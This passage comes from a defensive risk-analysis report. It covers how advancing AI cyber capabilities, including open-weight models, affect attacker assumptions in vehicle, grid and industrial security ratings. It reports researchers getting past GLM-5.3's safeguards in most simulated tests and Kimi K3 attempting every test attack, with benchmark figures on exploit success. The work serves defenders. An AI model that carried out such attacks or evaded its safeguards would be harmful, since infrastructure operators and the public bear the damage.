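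Knowing which command does harm is therefore the least established of the three abilities. The best model tested could produce a given harmful state in a simple process with surprising reliability. No public test has yet asked a model to choose the most damaging target in an unfamiliar plant, work out how to damage it and defeat its independent safety devices while staff respond. (All the models in PLCBench are also older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results say little about the current limit.)

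### How much knowledge an attacker needs

How much an attacker needs to know about the process depends on what the attacker wants. Assante and Lee considered it much easier to stop a control system than to manipulate it in a planned way, and AI doesn't change which is easier. A group that wants a ransom from a port can stop the cranes by erasing their controllers, without learning how a crane balances its load. The intruders in Poland similarly disabled equipment at wind farms they apparently knew little about.

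An attacker can also do damage by accident. Forescout's model destroyed a controller while trying to do something else, and Sabin notes that unexpected traffic alone can disrupt industrial equipment. It was never entirely safe to assume that unskilled attackers cause only small problems, and it becomes less safe if many more of them can reach a controller with a model that keeps trying actions until one has an effect.

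The knowledge barrier protects best against planned destruction, such as wrecking a chosen turbine or making a treatment plant deliver unsafe water without anyone noticing. Past attacks suggest that a few states had the necessary knowledge long ago. SentinelLabs, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, found sabotage software with core parts from 2005 that quietly falsified engineering calculations. Some of its functions acted only on simulations of extreme compression, such as those used to design nuclear weapons. Without help from an AI model, whoever wrote it understood the physics well enough to leave all other calculations unchanged.

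## How fast these abilities spread compared with the life of equipment

People with little money or training now get the attack abilities of the best AI models within months, while an owner may keep a substation or a ship for decades.

### From a restricted model to a free download

In April 2026 only selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, but GPT-5.5, a similarly capable model, was publicly available with safeguards. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that came close to both. Open-weight models of this kind are trained to a similar level by another company, not copied from the restricted model.

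| Type of model | Who can use it | What the developer can still do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | organisations the developer has chosen | monitor them and withdraw access |
| Public, with safeguards | anyone with an account | refuse requests, monitor use, ban accounts, repair the safeguards |
| Open-weight | anyone with enough computing power, owned or rented | almost nothing after release |

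The boundaries are a little less clear than they appear in the table. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Z.ai instead limited GLM-5.3 to testing by vetted security partners for two weeks, then published the weights.

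That last step is permanent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, pass on copies and run it where nobody monitors them. Safeguards on publicly available models also fail: Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, got past those of GLM-5.3 in most of their simulated tests. (They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.)

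Restricting a model gives defenders some time. Fasano and colleagues credit the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A software company can do a lot with a head start of four or five months, but a waterworks that stops its pumps for maintenance once a year may still be waiting to install the repairs when the open-weight model is released.

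In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was already too late to restrict such abilities to trusted users. This claim was slightly early, because the best open-weight model at the time was still well behind Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 closed most of the gap within about two months.

The claim that anyone can run GLM-5.3 needs qualification, because the model has 320 billion parameters (the numbers that make it up), far too many for an ordinary home computer. Most attackers would have to rent computing power, and the provider might notice them. This obstacle may not last long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year or less before, at least in general ability.

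### About half a year behind

Testers measure the lag by finding the earlier closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between them. AISI did this with 70 short tasks and its cyber ranges. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, uses an index that combines several tests of attack skills. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds a comparison on three new ranges with stronger defences.

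| Measured by | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 6–7 months |
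| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4–5 months |

The results are closer than they look in the last column. Barry counted back from October, when Epoch AI made the comparison, while AISI counts from one release to the next. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 came only four or five months after the GPT models on either side of it. Barry's method is still useful to an owner because it gives the age of the best attack ability that anyone can download today.

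AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed and then, in AISI's words, "broadly held". Two organisations found a lag of about half a year using different tests, which is good evidence for its size. The evidence for a trend is weaker, since each figure depends on a handful of models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some scores in Epoch AI's index come from only a few tests. AISI did not tune the open-weight models for its tasks and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

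Open-weight models are closer to the frontier in general ability than in attacks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, and the best American open-weight model 177 days behind. An owner should therefore not assume that a three-month lag also applies to attacks, although the difference is too small to matter much in planning.

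OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the lag stays between four and seven months, people could download a comparable model between March and June 2027. This is only an extrapolation. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest range on which AISI compared them, and other developers could take longer to match a single large advance at one company.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

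In July 2026 the British and American governments' testing institutes jointly examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before Moonshot published its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the best closed models. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

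| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws for which the model got its own code to run (ExploitBench) | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32 steps of The Last Ones | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader, by 32% to 24% on ExploitBench's overall score and by 17 steps to 11 on the range. It was roughly level on the range with Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps and completed no attacks. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so this comparison again puts the lag in the ability to spread through a network at about five months. Kimi K3 was much weaker at exploit development, where it never reached the most serious result.

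Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in these tests. The institutes called their assessment preliminary because they could run only a few tests, and their estimate of its overall ability depends on ExploitBench alone. If Kimi K3's true success rate on the range is 10%, an attacker would need 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success.

The finding that Kimi K3 was far behind became much less useful to owners three months later, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to a closed model from June. Moonshot had deliberately reduced the new model's attack abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Both reports can be true, since the model might have done even better without the reduction, so a developer's promise to limit a model's attack abilities does not mean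 that the model is harmless.

### The price of the same work

An attacker with little money benefits when a given level of ability becomes cheaper, even if the best models do not improve. AISI compared prices for tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Earlier closed model | Cost per task | Later open-weight model | Cost per task | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
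| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 45 |

The open-weight models came out four and five months after the closed ones. The two falls in cost differ too much to support a single yearly rate. They also overstate the savings on difficult attacks, because they were measured on tasks that both models always solve, which are the easier ones. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so an attacker's costs could differ.

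An attacker with $500 could have paid for 40 such tasks with Opus 4.5 and about 1,800 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Few attacks on one site need that many, so the lower price matters more to someone who wants to try the same attack at 200 small sites. One run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, so 200 runs of that length would cost $17,000. They would cost $9,200 with GLM-5.2, at $46 a run.

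DeepSeek V4-Pro would cut the bill to $238, but it made less progress on that range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for attacks even when it was new. If a model fails at the same obstacle every time, 200 cheap attempts are no better than one. An attacker still needs a capable enough model, and its price determines how many sites are worth trying.

Harder work costs more, but an individual can now afford it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a working exploit for a popular web browser with about $1,000 of computing. At $100 an hour, the same money would buy ten hours of a specialist's time.

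Cheaper AI does not lower an attacker's other costs. An attacker still has to buy a copy of the pump controller to test an attack on it, and pay the seller's price for a stolen login. AI therefore helps a poor attacker most at sites with factory passwords and equipment open to the internet, where neither purchase is necessary.

### Equipment that outlasts the forecast

Six months is short compared with the life of the equipment. NIST puts the lifetime of OT components at 10 to 15 years. S&P Global Mobility put the average age of cars and light trucks on American roads at 12.8 years in 2025. The International Maritime Organization's construction standards require oil tankers and bulk carriers to have a design life of at least 25 years. Substations contain some of the oldest equipment. The US Department of Energy reported in 2014 that the country's large power transformers were 38 to 40 years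 old on average.

Security rules are revised more often than power transformers are replaced, but much less often than new AI models are released. FERC approved CIP-003-9, the North American rule on suppliers' remote access to small sites, in 2023, and it took effect in April 2026. In 2022, NERC warned of coordinated attacks on small sites, and FERC approved the resulting rule, CIP-003-11, in 2026. If owners again get about three years to comply, that rule will take effect about seven years after the warning. The second edition of the vehicle standard is due in 2029 at the earliest, eight years after the first.

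| Period | Length | Six-month lags that fit into it |
|---|---|---|
| North American grid rule, from approval to effect | about 3 years | 6 |
| Vehicle standard, from first to second edition | at least 8 years | 16 |
| Industrial controller, working life | 10–15 years | 20–30 |
| Car on American roads, average age | 12.8 years | 26 |
| Oil tanker, design life | at least 25 years | 50 |
| Large American transformer, average age | about 40 years | about 80 |

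A ship ordered in 2025 might enter service in 2027 and sail until 2052. Its designers would have followed the 2024 shipping rules, which mostly assume casual or accidental misuse.

These comparisons somewhat overstate the problem. A forty-year-old transformer has no password to steal, and its owner can replace its control electronics several times during its life. Car makers can update the software in vehicles already on the road.

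A controller may have too little memory to check whether a command is genuine, and separating a ship's networks may require rewiring part of the ship. An owner who chose such equipment assuming that attackers would stay unskilled cannot correct the mistake with a software update.

### Five years at the measured pace

Could a designer simply forecast the attacker of 2031 or 2047 and build for that? AISI's estimate that time horizons, the length of expert task a model completes alone, double every 4.7 months shows why this does not work. Over five years, that gives:

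60 months ÷ 4.7 months ≈ 12.8 doublings

2^12.8 ≈ 7,000

Seven thousand times the 16-minute horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is almost 1,900 hours, or about a year of full-time work by an expert. A small change in the doubling time gives a very different answer:

| Doubling time | Doublings in five years | Growth | 16 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 7.5 | 180 times | 48 hours |
| 5.0 months | 12.0 | 4,100 times | 1,100 hours |
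| 4.7 months | 12.8 | 7,000 times | 1,900 hours |
| 4.1 months | 14.6 | 25,000 times | 6,800 hours |

AISI published the 8-month and 4.7-month estimates three months apart. A designer who relied on the earlier one would have planned for an attacker in 2030 who can complete a week's expert work, while the later one would have meant planning for a year's work. Leaving out one model at a time gives AISI a range of 4.1 to 5.0 months, and even that range changes the result sixfold.

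Models may not reach a factor of 7,000. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, so nobody has measured anything close to 1,900 hours. Progress could slow if developers run short of money or computing power, or if long attacks require something that short ones do not. It could also outpace both estimates, as it did with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A horizon 7,000 times as long would not mean 7,000 times as much damage, because an attack still requires access to the target and someone who wants to carry it out.

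Doubling every 4.7 months for 20 years gives 51 doublings, which would turn 16 minutes into about 70 billion years of non-stop expert work. No attack takes that long, so the trend must stop being meaningful at some point, and nobody knows when. A single description of the attacker's skill and time therefore cannot be right for the whole life of a 20-year asset, whether the designer assumes today's attacker or extends the curve. The designer can leave room for stronger protection and decide in advance what would be a reason to revisit the assumption.

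Some protections do not depend on a forecast of attackers' abilities. A mechanical relief valve opens at its set pressure no matter how capable the intruder is, as long as no computer can change the setting. Such devices are more valuable when the future attacker is uncertain, because an owner can choose them without knowing who will attack.

### The British assessment to 2028

Official forecasts cover much shorter periods. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* looks ahead to 2028. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave one of its judgements in a mid-2026 lecture hosted by RUSI, a defence research institute. The judgement was that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale.

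"Likely" means roughly 55% to 75% on the probability scale shared by British intelligence analysts, so the agency leaves a chance of roughly 25% to 45% that this will not happen by 2028. The NCSC was more confident about a broader claim in its earlier assessment, which ran to 2027. It judged it "almost certain", at least 95% on the same scale, that AI would keep making parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient.

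The judgement about old technology concerns known flaws, so it does not depend on AI finding new ones. This makes it especially relevant to OT, where repairs are slow. Owners can act on it without predicting what the next AI model will be able to do, because they can already look up the known flaws in their equipment.

On 3 November 2026 the agency issued a more direct warning. The headline of its announcement, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, says the UK is "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", and the text says years of "tech on the cheap" have left organisations exposed. News reports were less firm. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) says Britain "should be prepared" for such an attack and that China is likely the best equipped to carry one out. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face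 AI cyberattacks* (2026) uses the word "likely", mentions criminals as well as states, and lists ransomware as a possibility.

Under a broad definition of "AI-powered attack", the American warning of August 2026 about AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers already describes one. An attack in which a model reaches a power station's controls on its own and stops a turbine would be far more serious, and the public wording gives no probability for it. The warning is a good reason for owners to repair known weaknesses by 2028, but it is not a forecast of blackouts.

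### Motive and organisation as limits

The same agency provides some of the best evidence that ability alone does not cause attacks. Computer Weekly reports that Horne attributed three quarters of the past year's attacks on critical infrastructure to hostile states. Those states had skilled staff and money before AI, so they did not need a cheap open-weight model to get started. They also have reasons to hold back, since cutting off another country's electricity risks retaliation.

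A model that can break into a network does only part of a ransomware group's work. The group still needs people to negotiate with the victim and turn the payment into usable money. Stopping a city's water supply also attracts far more police attention than locking an accountancy firm's files. If the NCSC is right that AI will hardly change attackers' goals, most people who could attack a waterworks will still not want to.

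This argument is strong for any one person but weaker for a growing population. Suppose 1,000 specialists are able to attack a small waterworks and 1% of them want to, giving 10 attackers. If cheap models raise the number of able people to 100,000, and only 0.1% of the newcomers want to attack, there are about 100 more attackers. These figures are invented, but they show that the number of attackers can rise even when the newcomers are much less inclined to attack than the specialists were.

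The British figures may also include attacks by people not working for a state. The NCSC handled 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026. If a quarter of these had no link to a state, as in the past year's attacks, that would be about 50 in five months. The incident count and the quarter may measure different things, and probably few of the 50 involved machinery. Even so, a small site cannot safely assume that only a foreign government would have a motive to attack it.

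## Recalculating old ratings for an attacker with AI

In the vehicle industry's points system, a remote attack's feasibility rating can rise from very low to high if AI cuts the work from six months to one. All the inputs in these calculations are illustrative. Testers have measured AI on office networks and industrial controllers, and applying their results to a car takes judgement. A sixfold speedup is plausible, though. Palo Alto Networks said AI did a year's penetration testing in under three weeks, and at that rate six months' work would take about ten days.

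### A remote attack on a connected vehicle

Suppose an analyst in 2021 scored an attack through a car's mobile data connection. An expert would need up to six months, an ordinary computer, and some documents shared only between the manufacturer and its suppliers, and could try as often as they liked. In the table, AI first shortens the work, then also lets a proficient attacker do it instead of an expert.

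| Factor | Without AI | AI saves time | AI saves time and skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 6 months: 17 | up to 1 month: 4 | up to 1 month: 4 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | expert: 6 | proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | restricted: 3 | restricted: 3 | restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0 | unlimited: 0 | unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | standard: 0 | standard: 0 |
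| Total | 26 | 13 | 10 |
| Feasibility | very low | high | high |

If the attack would do major harm, its risk value in the example risk matrix rises from 1 to 4 on the standard's five-point scale.

These points come from Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434, which Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce. As with the driverless truck, the result depends on which published time scale the analyst uses:

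| Time scale as given by | Points for 6 months | Without AI | One month | One month, proficient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breier and Hou | 17 | 26, very low | 13, high | 10, high |
| Abouelnaga and Jakobs | 10 | 19, medium | 13, high | 10, high |
| Röttgermann and colleagues | 4 | 13, high | 10, high | 7, high |

An attack that takes a month has high feasibility on every scale. On the last scale, its feasibility was already high without AI, so the rating does not change. Röttgermann and colleagues appear to cite a different annex and may have used a draft of the standard, so the Annex G points are the safer choice. Using those points also changes the score of the six-month attack on the driverless truck from 18 (medium) to 31 (very low).

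### Why elapsed time outweighs the other factors

In Annex G, increasing the time an attack takes from one month to six adds 13 points. No other factor can add more than 11 in total, and the medium and low bands together span only 11 points. Cutting the time from six months to one can therefore move an attack's rating straight from very low to high. Replacing an expert with a proficient attacker removes only 3 points, which can change the rating by one grade at most.

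The other four factors can combine in 256 ways. Cutting the work from six months to one month changes the rating in 160 of them, and in 28 the new rating is high. In those 28, the four factors add up to 9 points or less. A manufacturer with thousands of old ratings could check attacks with these combinations first.

A small reduction in the time an attack takes can lower its rating more than a large one. An attack whose time falls from six months to five weeks keeps all 17 points, but it loses 13 of them if the time then falls to four weeks. Analysts who recorded only "up to six months" cannot tell how close an attack was to the boundary, so the actual estimate is worth recording.

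The size of the step is also questionable. Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, criticised a draft method for industrial plants that multiplied likelihood by impact. The numbers on such scales only put the categories in order, so nobody knows whether a 4 is twice as bad as a 2. The same objection applies to adding points. The step from one month to six is worth 13 points on one published time scale, 6 on another and 3 on the third, and none of these values is a measurement. The recalculation therefore shows how a rating changes when the attacker is faster, but not how much easier the attack has become.

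Analysts can use the existing method to update an old rating for AI. Breier and Hou explain that under Annex G, analysts estimate how long an attack would take based on what experts know at the time of the rating. If experts now use AI models, an estimate from 2021 is out of date.

### An attack that needs the part in hand

AI makes less difference when the attacker has to physically handle the vehicle. Suppose that without AI, an expert needs a month, confidential documents, specially made equipment and access that is hard to get. With AI, a proficient attacker can do the work in a week. The last two columns assume that the attacker works on a spare part at home instead of on the victim's vehicle.

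| Factor | Vehicle, no AI | Vehicle, AI | Spare part, no AI | Spare part, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge (confidential) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment (bespoke) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 34 | 28 | 24 | 18 |
| Feasibility | very low | very low | low | medium |

For the attack on the victim's vehicle, AI lowers the total by 6 points, but the rating stays the same. Even if AI let an amateur finish in a day, the total would be 24 and the feasibility would be low. A model cannot open a locked garage or build a measuring instrument. It may reduce the knowledge an attacker needs, since the models in PLCBench worked out parts of an unfamiliar process by experiment, but the example does not adjust that factor.

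An attacker can avoid the main obstacle, limited access to the vehicle, by buying a spare part. Breier and Hou treat access as unlimited for an analyst who buys a part of the same type, provided that what the analyst learns also works on other vehicles, for example because they share a secret key. In that case, AI raises the rating from low to medium. A very low rating for a physical attack is therefore safe only if the attacker needs the victim's own vehicle.

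The attacker may also have an easier way in. Breier and Hou reviewed ten published attacks on vehicle components, and seven used a function meant for debugging, programming, starting, diagnosing or updating the part. Reading data through a debugging connection left open has high feasibility for every type of attacker they consider, with or without AI. Because the easiest path determines the risk, an open connection can make the 34-point attack irrelevant.

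### Two methods that do not register the change

A company that rates feasibility by attack vector alone would give both attacks the same rating as before, because only distance counts:

| Where the attacker has to be | Feasibility |
|---|---|
| anywhere on the network | high |
| nearby, for example within radio range | medium |
| already on the system | low |
| touching the equipment | very low |

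In the first example, the detailed points system therefore gives the same rating as the crudest method once the attacker has AI. A company that used the crude method was better prepared for AI, but only by luck.

CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, also fixes the result for physical attacks. The highest exploitability score they can reach is:

8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.91

Every score up to 1.05 counts as very low, so no physical attack can get a higher rating, however little effort it takes.

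*LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, compares CVSS with a method from OWASP, a web security organisation, that scores the attacker's skill. It raises a possible defence of CVSS for leaving skill out. With so many ready-made exploits and language models available, one could argue that knowledge is no longer an obstacle worth scoring. This works reasonably well for remote attacks. But if attacks now require less skill, physical attacks should also get somewhat easier, and their rating cannot rise under CVSS.

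### An attacker between two industrial security levels

IEC 62443 has no points to recalculate, but its levels assume that an attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation rise more or less together. Suppose someone with a few hundred dollars, ordinary computer skills and only a passing interest in a waterworks has an AI model that can write working attack code for its pump controller. The description fits none of the levels for deliberate attackers:

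| Criterion | This attacker | SL 2 | SL 3 | SL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means | sophisticated | no match | match | match |
| Resources | low | match | no match | no match |
| Skills | generic | match | no match | no match |
| Motivation | low | match | no match | no match |

An owner who rates the person behind the attack would choose SL 2, which matches on three of the four criteria, while one who rates the attack that reaches the controller would choose SL 3. At the waterworks, this choice determines whether the pump manufacturer can log in from outside with only a password.

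The manufacturers' explanations of the levels support both choices. PLCnext associates SL 2 with automated tools used against many plants, and SL 3 with tools adapted to one particular plant. An AI model can fit both descriptions, because it runs automatically and writes a new script for each controller it finds. Schneider Electric's table describes the sophisticated means of SL 3 as an attack and those of SL 4 as a campaign. One person who used a model against 200 sites would arguably be running a campaign, but with the resources of what the table calls an isolated individual.

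The case for SL 2 is that an attacker with little money or interest gives up early, as the one in Monterrey did after a few likely passwords failed. The case for SL 3 is that a controller has to withstand the command it receives, whoever sent it. SL 3 seems better for logins and for checking which device is sending commands, because a well-equipped amateur would test those measures. The owner can set SL 3 for these two alone.

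Railway engineers already have a way to handle attackers whose skills and resources do not match. Braband describes a German railway standard that combines the two in a grid, and EULYNX, EUG, RCA and OCORA's *Security Guideline* (2023), from four European railway groups, contains the same grid:

| Know-how | Low resources | Moderate resources | Extended resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | SL 2 | SL 3 | SL 4 |
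| Specific to the system | SL 3 | SL 3 | SL 4 |
| Extended | SL 3 | SL 4 | SL 4 |

If the analyst counts the AI model's know-how as the attacker's own, the amateur moves down the first column of the grid from SL 2 to SL 3. Otherwise the amateur stays at SL 2, because the grid does not include the attacker's tools. The grid also rests on the assumption that an attacker with more money than skill can buy the skill. A cheap AI model can give an attacker some of that skill without the money.

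The German method then lowers the level by one if the attacker has to come to the site, if investigators could trace the attack, or if the attack has little effect on safety. With AI, the level for a remote attack that meets none of these conditions rises from SL 2 to SL 3, and the level for an attack on site rises from SL 1 to SL 2. In the vehicle examples, only the rating for the remote attack changed.

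The railway groups' guideline also covers assumptions that become outdated. A small railway may exclude state attackers, for example, but must re-check such exclusions periodically or be ready to deal with an excluded attacker within a reasonable time.

Amateurs with good tools fit these categories poorly even before AI. *Attacking Operational Technology Without Specialized Knowledge* (Kempinski, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2024) studied attacks from 1988 to 2022 and described an "unspecialized OT attacker" who chooses a target deliberately but has only basic skills and ready-made tools. The paper identified at least one such tool for every step of an attack and noted that earlier lists of attacker types left this person out. In one example, a hospital caretaker used a password-cracking program to get into computers, including one that ran the heating and ventilation.

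This attacker cannot build tools and can modify them only slightly. Kempinski and colleagues held that creating any tool that interacts with OT generally requires specialised knowledge. An AI model that writes and adapts scripts partly removes that limit, so the mismatch is probably wider now than when they described it.

One remedy is to record each characteristic separately, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) does with six attributes for people who might misuse AI models. Another is to change the levels themselves. Industrial Cyber's *The Mental Miser of the OT Security World* describes a discussion among IEC 62443 specialists, most of whom agreed that the definitions needed revision.

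### If AI saves less time or still needs an expert

The results optimistically assume that AI saves a lot of time and needs no supervision. In the remote example, it saved five months out of six. If it saved only half as much, the work would take three and a half months and still score 17 points. In the physical example, half the saving would mean the work took about two and a half weeks, which scores the same 4 points as a month. If an expert has to supervise the AI, the 6 points for expertise stay in both examples.

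| What AI can do | Remote vehicle attack | Attack on the victim's vehicle | IEC 62443 attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full time saving, no expert needed | 10, high | 28, very low | fits no level |
| Full time saving, expert supervises | 13, high | 31, very low | roughly SL 3 |
| Half the time saving, no expert needed | 23, low | 31, very low | fits no level |
| Half the time saving, expert supervises | 26, very low | 34, very low | roughly SL 3 |

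Only the result for the physical attack holds under every combination. The remote attack keeps its high rating under an expert's supervision, but one more point would make it medium. It loses that rating with the smaller time saving, though this depends on where in the band its original time fell. If the attack originally took seven weeks, half the saving would still cut it to about four weeks and remove 13 points.

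Time does not affect an IEC 62443 rating because the security levels do not mention it. Whether the model needs expert supervision matters much more. An amateur who has to bring in a control systems expert becomes part of a small group with specific skills and more than minimal resources, which is close to the standard's description of SL 3. The mismatch exists only if the model can replace the expert.

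Models have already succeeded without expert help on AISI's hardest office range and against the open controllers in PLCBench, but Forescout's specialists had to guide an older model through an attack on a protected controller.

For vehicles, *GARAGE* (2026) tested how well language models draft attack paths for a threat analysis. Commercial models averaged 59 out of 100 for reconstructing valid paths, even without direct information about the attacks. Checking whether a path would work requires detailed knowledge of the target, and the study leaves that check to a human expert. The tested models included Gemini 3.0 Flash, which is well behind the best models of December 2026, so the need for an expert may already be smaller.

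A cautious manufacturer would therefore, for now, use the second row, which assumes that AI saves the attacker time but an expert still supervises. The remote attack is rated high in that row too, so the lack of proof that amateurs can carry it out without an expert is no reason to keep the old rating.

### Published recalculations

Two vehicle studies from late 2026 found falls of similar size when they changed what the attacker knows, although neither is about an attacker who uses AI.

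The first study, *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026), compared an attacker who has the confidential design data of a lane-keeping system with one who has only recordings of normal driving. Both could push a simulated vehicle out of its lane with few alarms. The second attacker's score was 13 points lower, which raised the feasibility rating from low to high. On the Annex G scale, the change from confidential to public knowledge accounts for 7 of those points, so the remaining 6 must come from other factors.

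The simulated vehicle weighed 380 kg and moved at 20 km/h, and both attackers already had access to its network. The result is therefore better evidence about the scoring than about the danger on a motorway.

ud din and Ahmed also found that the standard's risk calculation gives the same maximum value to attacks that are very different to detect. None of their detectors raised an alarm more than 2.4% of the time during the stealthy attack, compared with 66% to 100% for conventional attacks. They propose adding detection to the risk calculation. This would matter for AI, since GPT-6 Astra had improved at breaking in but hardly at evading detection in Irregular's tests.

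In the second study, Breier and Hou compared the first person to carry out a hardware attack with a follower who copies the published procedure. For an attack on a part's start-up or update check, the first attacker needs 27 points (very low) and the follower 11 (high). Both are experts, and the whole difference comes from the time needed, which falls from up to six months to up to a week. An AI model that adapts a known attack to a new part would have much the same effect as a published procedure. The follower's rating also depends on access, and is medium for a workshop employee and low for a stranger who needs the victim's vehicle, so the same attack can get all four ratings.

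Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did recalculate risks for attackers with AI. They built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, including the disruption of small and large infrastructure. Each model multiplies four quantities:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

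The expected number of successful attacks is the number of groups multiplied by the attempts each makes and the chance that an attempt succeeds, so it can grow much faster than any one of these. In an invented example, 20 groups each try once a year with a 5% chance of success, which gives one success a year on average. If AI raises this to 30 groups, 1.5 attempts each and a 10% chance, the average rises to 4.5, although no figure has more than doubled. A vehicle feasibility rating reflects only the effort behind one attack, so it would not reflect the extra groups and attempts.

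With the AI of October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine models. It fell for espionage by the most capable groups and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to estimates that AI tools would hinder these attackers and partly to how their method handled uncertainty. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. For infrastructure, the number of attackers grew more at large sites, but the number of successful attacks grew more at small ones. This partly supports the concern about small wind farms and waterworks.

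The evidence behind these figures is thin. Nine human experts made estimates for one model, ransomware against small companies. For all nine models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the values. For the ransomware model, the human experts expected a much larger rise in risk than the simulated ones did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

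The results are also old by AI standards. For large infrastructure, the simulated experts assumed that AI could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits, but the exploit tests of 2026 show that this no longer holds. The researchers estimated a significantly higher risk from a future AI that solves every task in their two benchmarks, and that estimate is probably the better guide to late 2026.

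Another proposal, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), uses networks of linked probabilities to decide when AI makes a threat unacceptable, with phishing as its example. Its evidence includes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 produced a working phishing site in 31% of attempts. The method may well suit grids and vehicles, but an analyst who used evidence that old would be assessing an attacker from three years ago.

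## Competing ways to set the assumed attacker

Specialists disagree about what should replace an outdated assumed attacker. Some would keep the present levels and enforce basic security faster, while others would raise the minimum level for every connected site. A third group defines the attacker by its staff, time and money. A fourth starts from the harm an attack could cause and assumes the intruder is already inside. The nuclear industry has an official body describe the attacker and revise the description. An owner can combine these approaches, but would spend the next $100,000 differently under each.

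### Faster basic measures

The NCSC would start with measures that most owners have known about for years. Its advice of 1 December 2026, which Peter Haigh wrote for the NCSC in response to the Zero Energy results, also questions risk analyses from 2025 or earlier. KBY Technologies reports three priorities, in this order:

- Shrink the part of the network that faces the internet. Owners should disconnect whatever does not need the connection, repair the rest "within hours (rather than days)" and monitor it continuously.
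- Take old systems offline. If the owner cannot scan, repair or monitor an internet-facing system, the owner should plan to replace or remove it, and assume until then that an intruder may already be in it.
- Strengthen everything else, with better logins, tested backups, practice for incidents and no unsupported software.

The SANS Institute, an American security training company, published a similar list for OT in 2022. Its five critical controls are an incident response plan, a network layout that staff can defend, monitoring of the control network, secure remote access, and vulnerability fixes prioritized by risk. Neither list requires the owner to decide who might attack.

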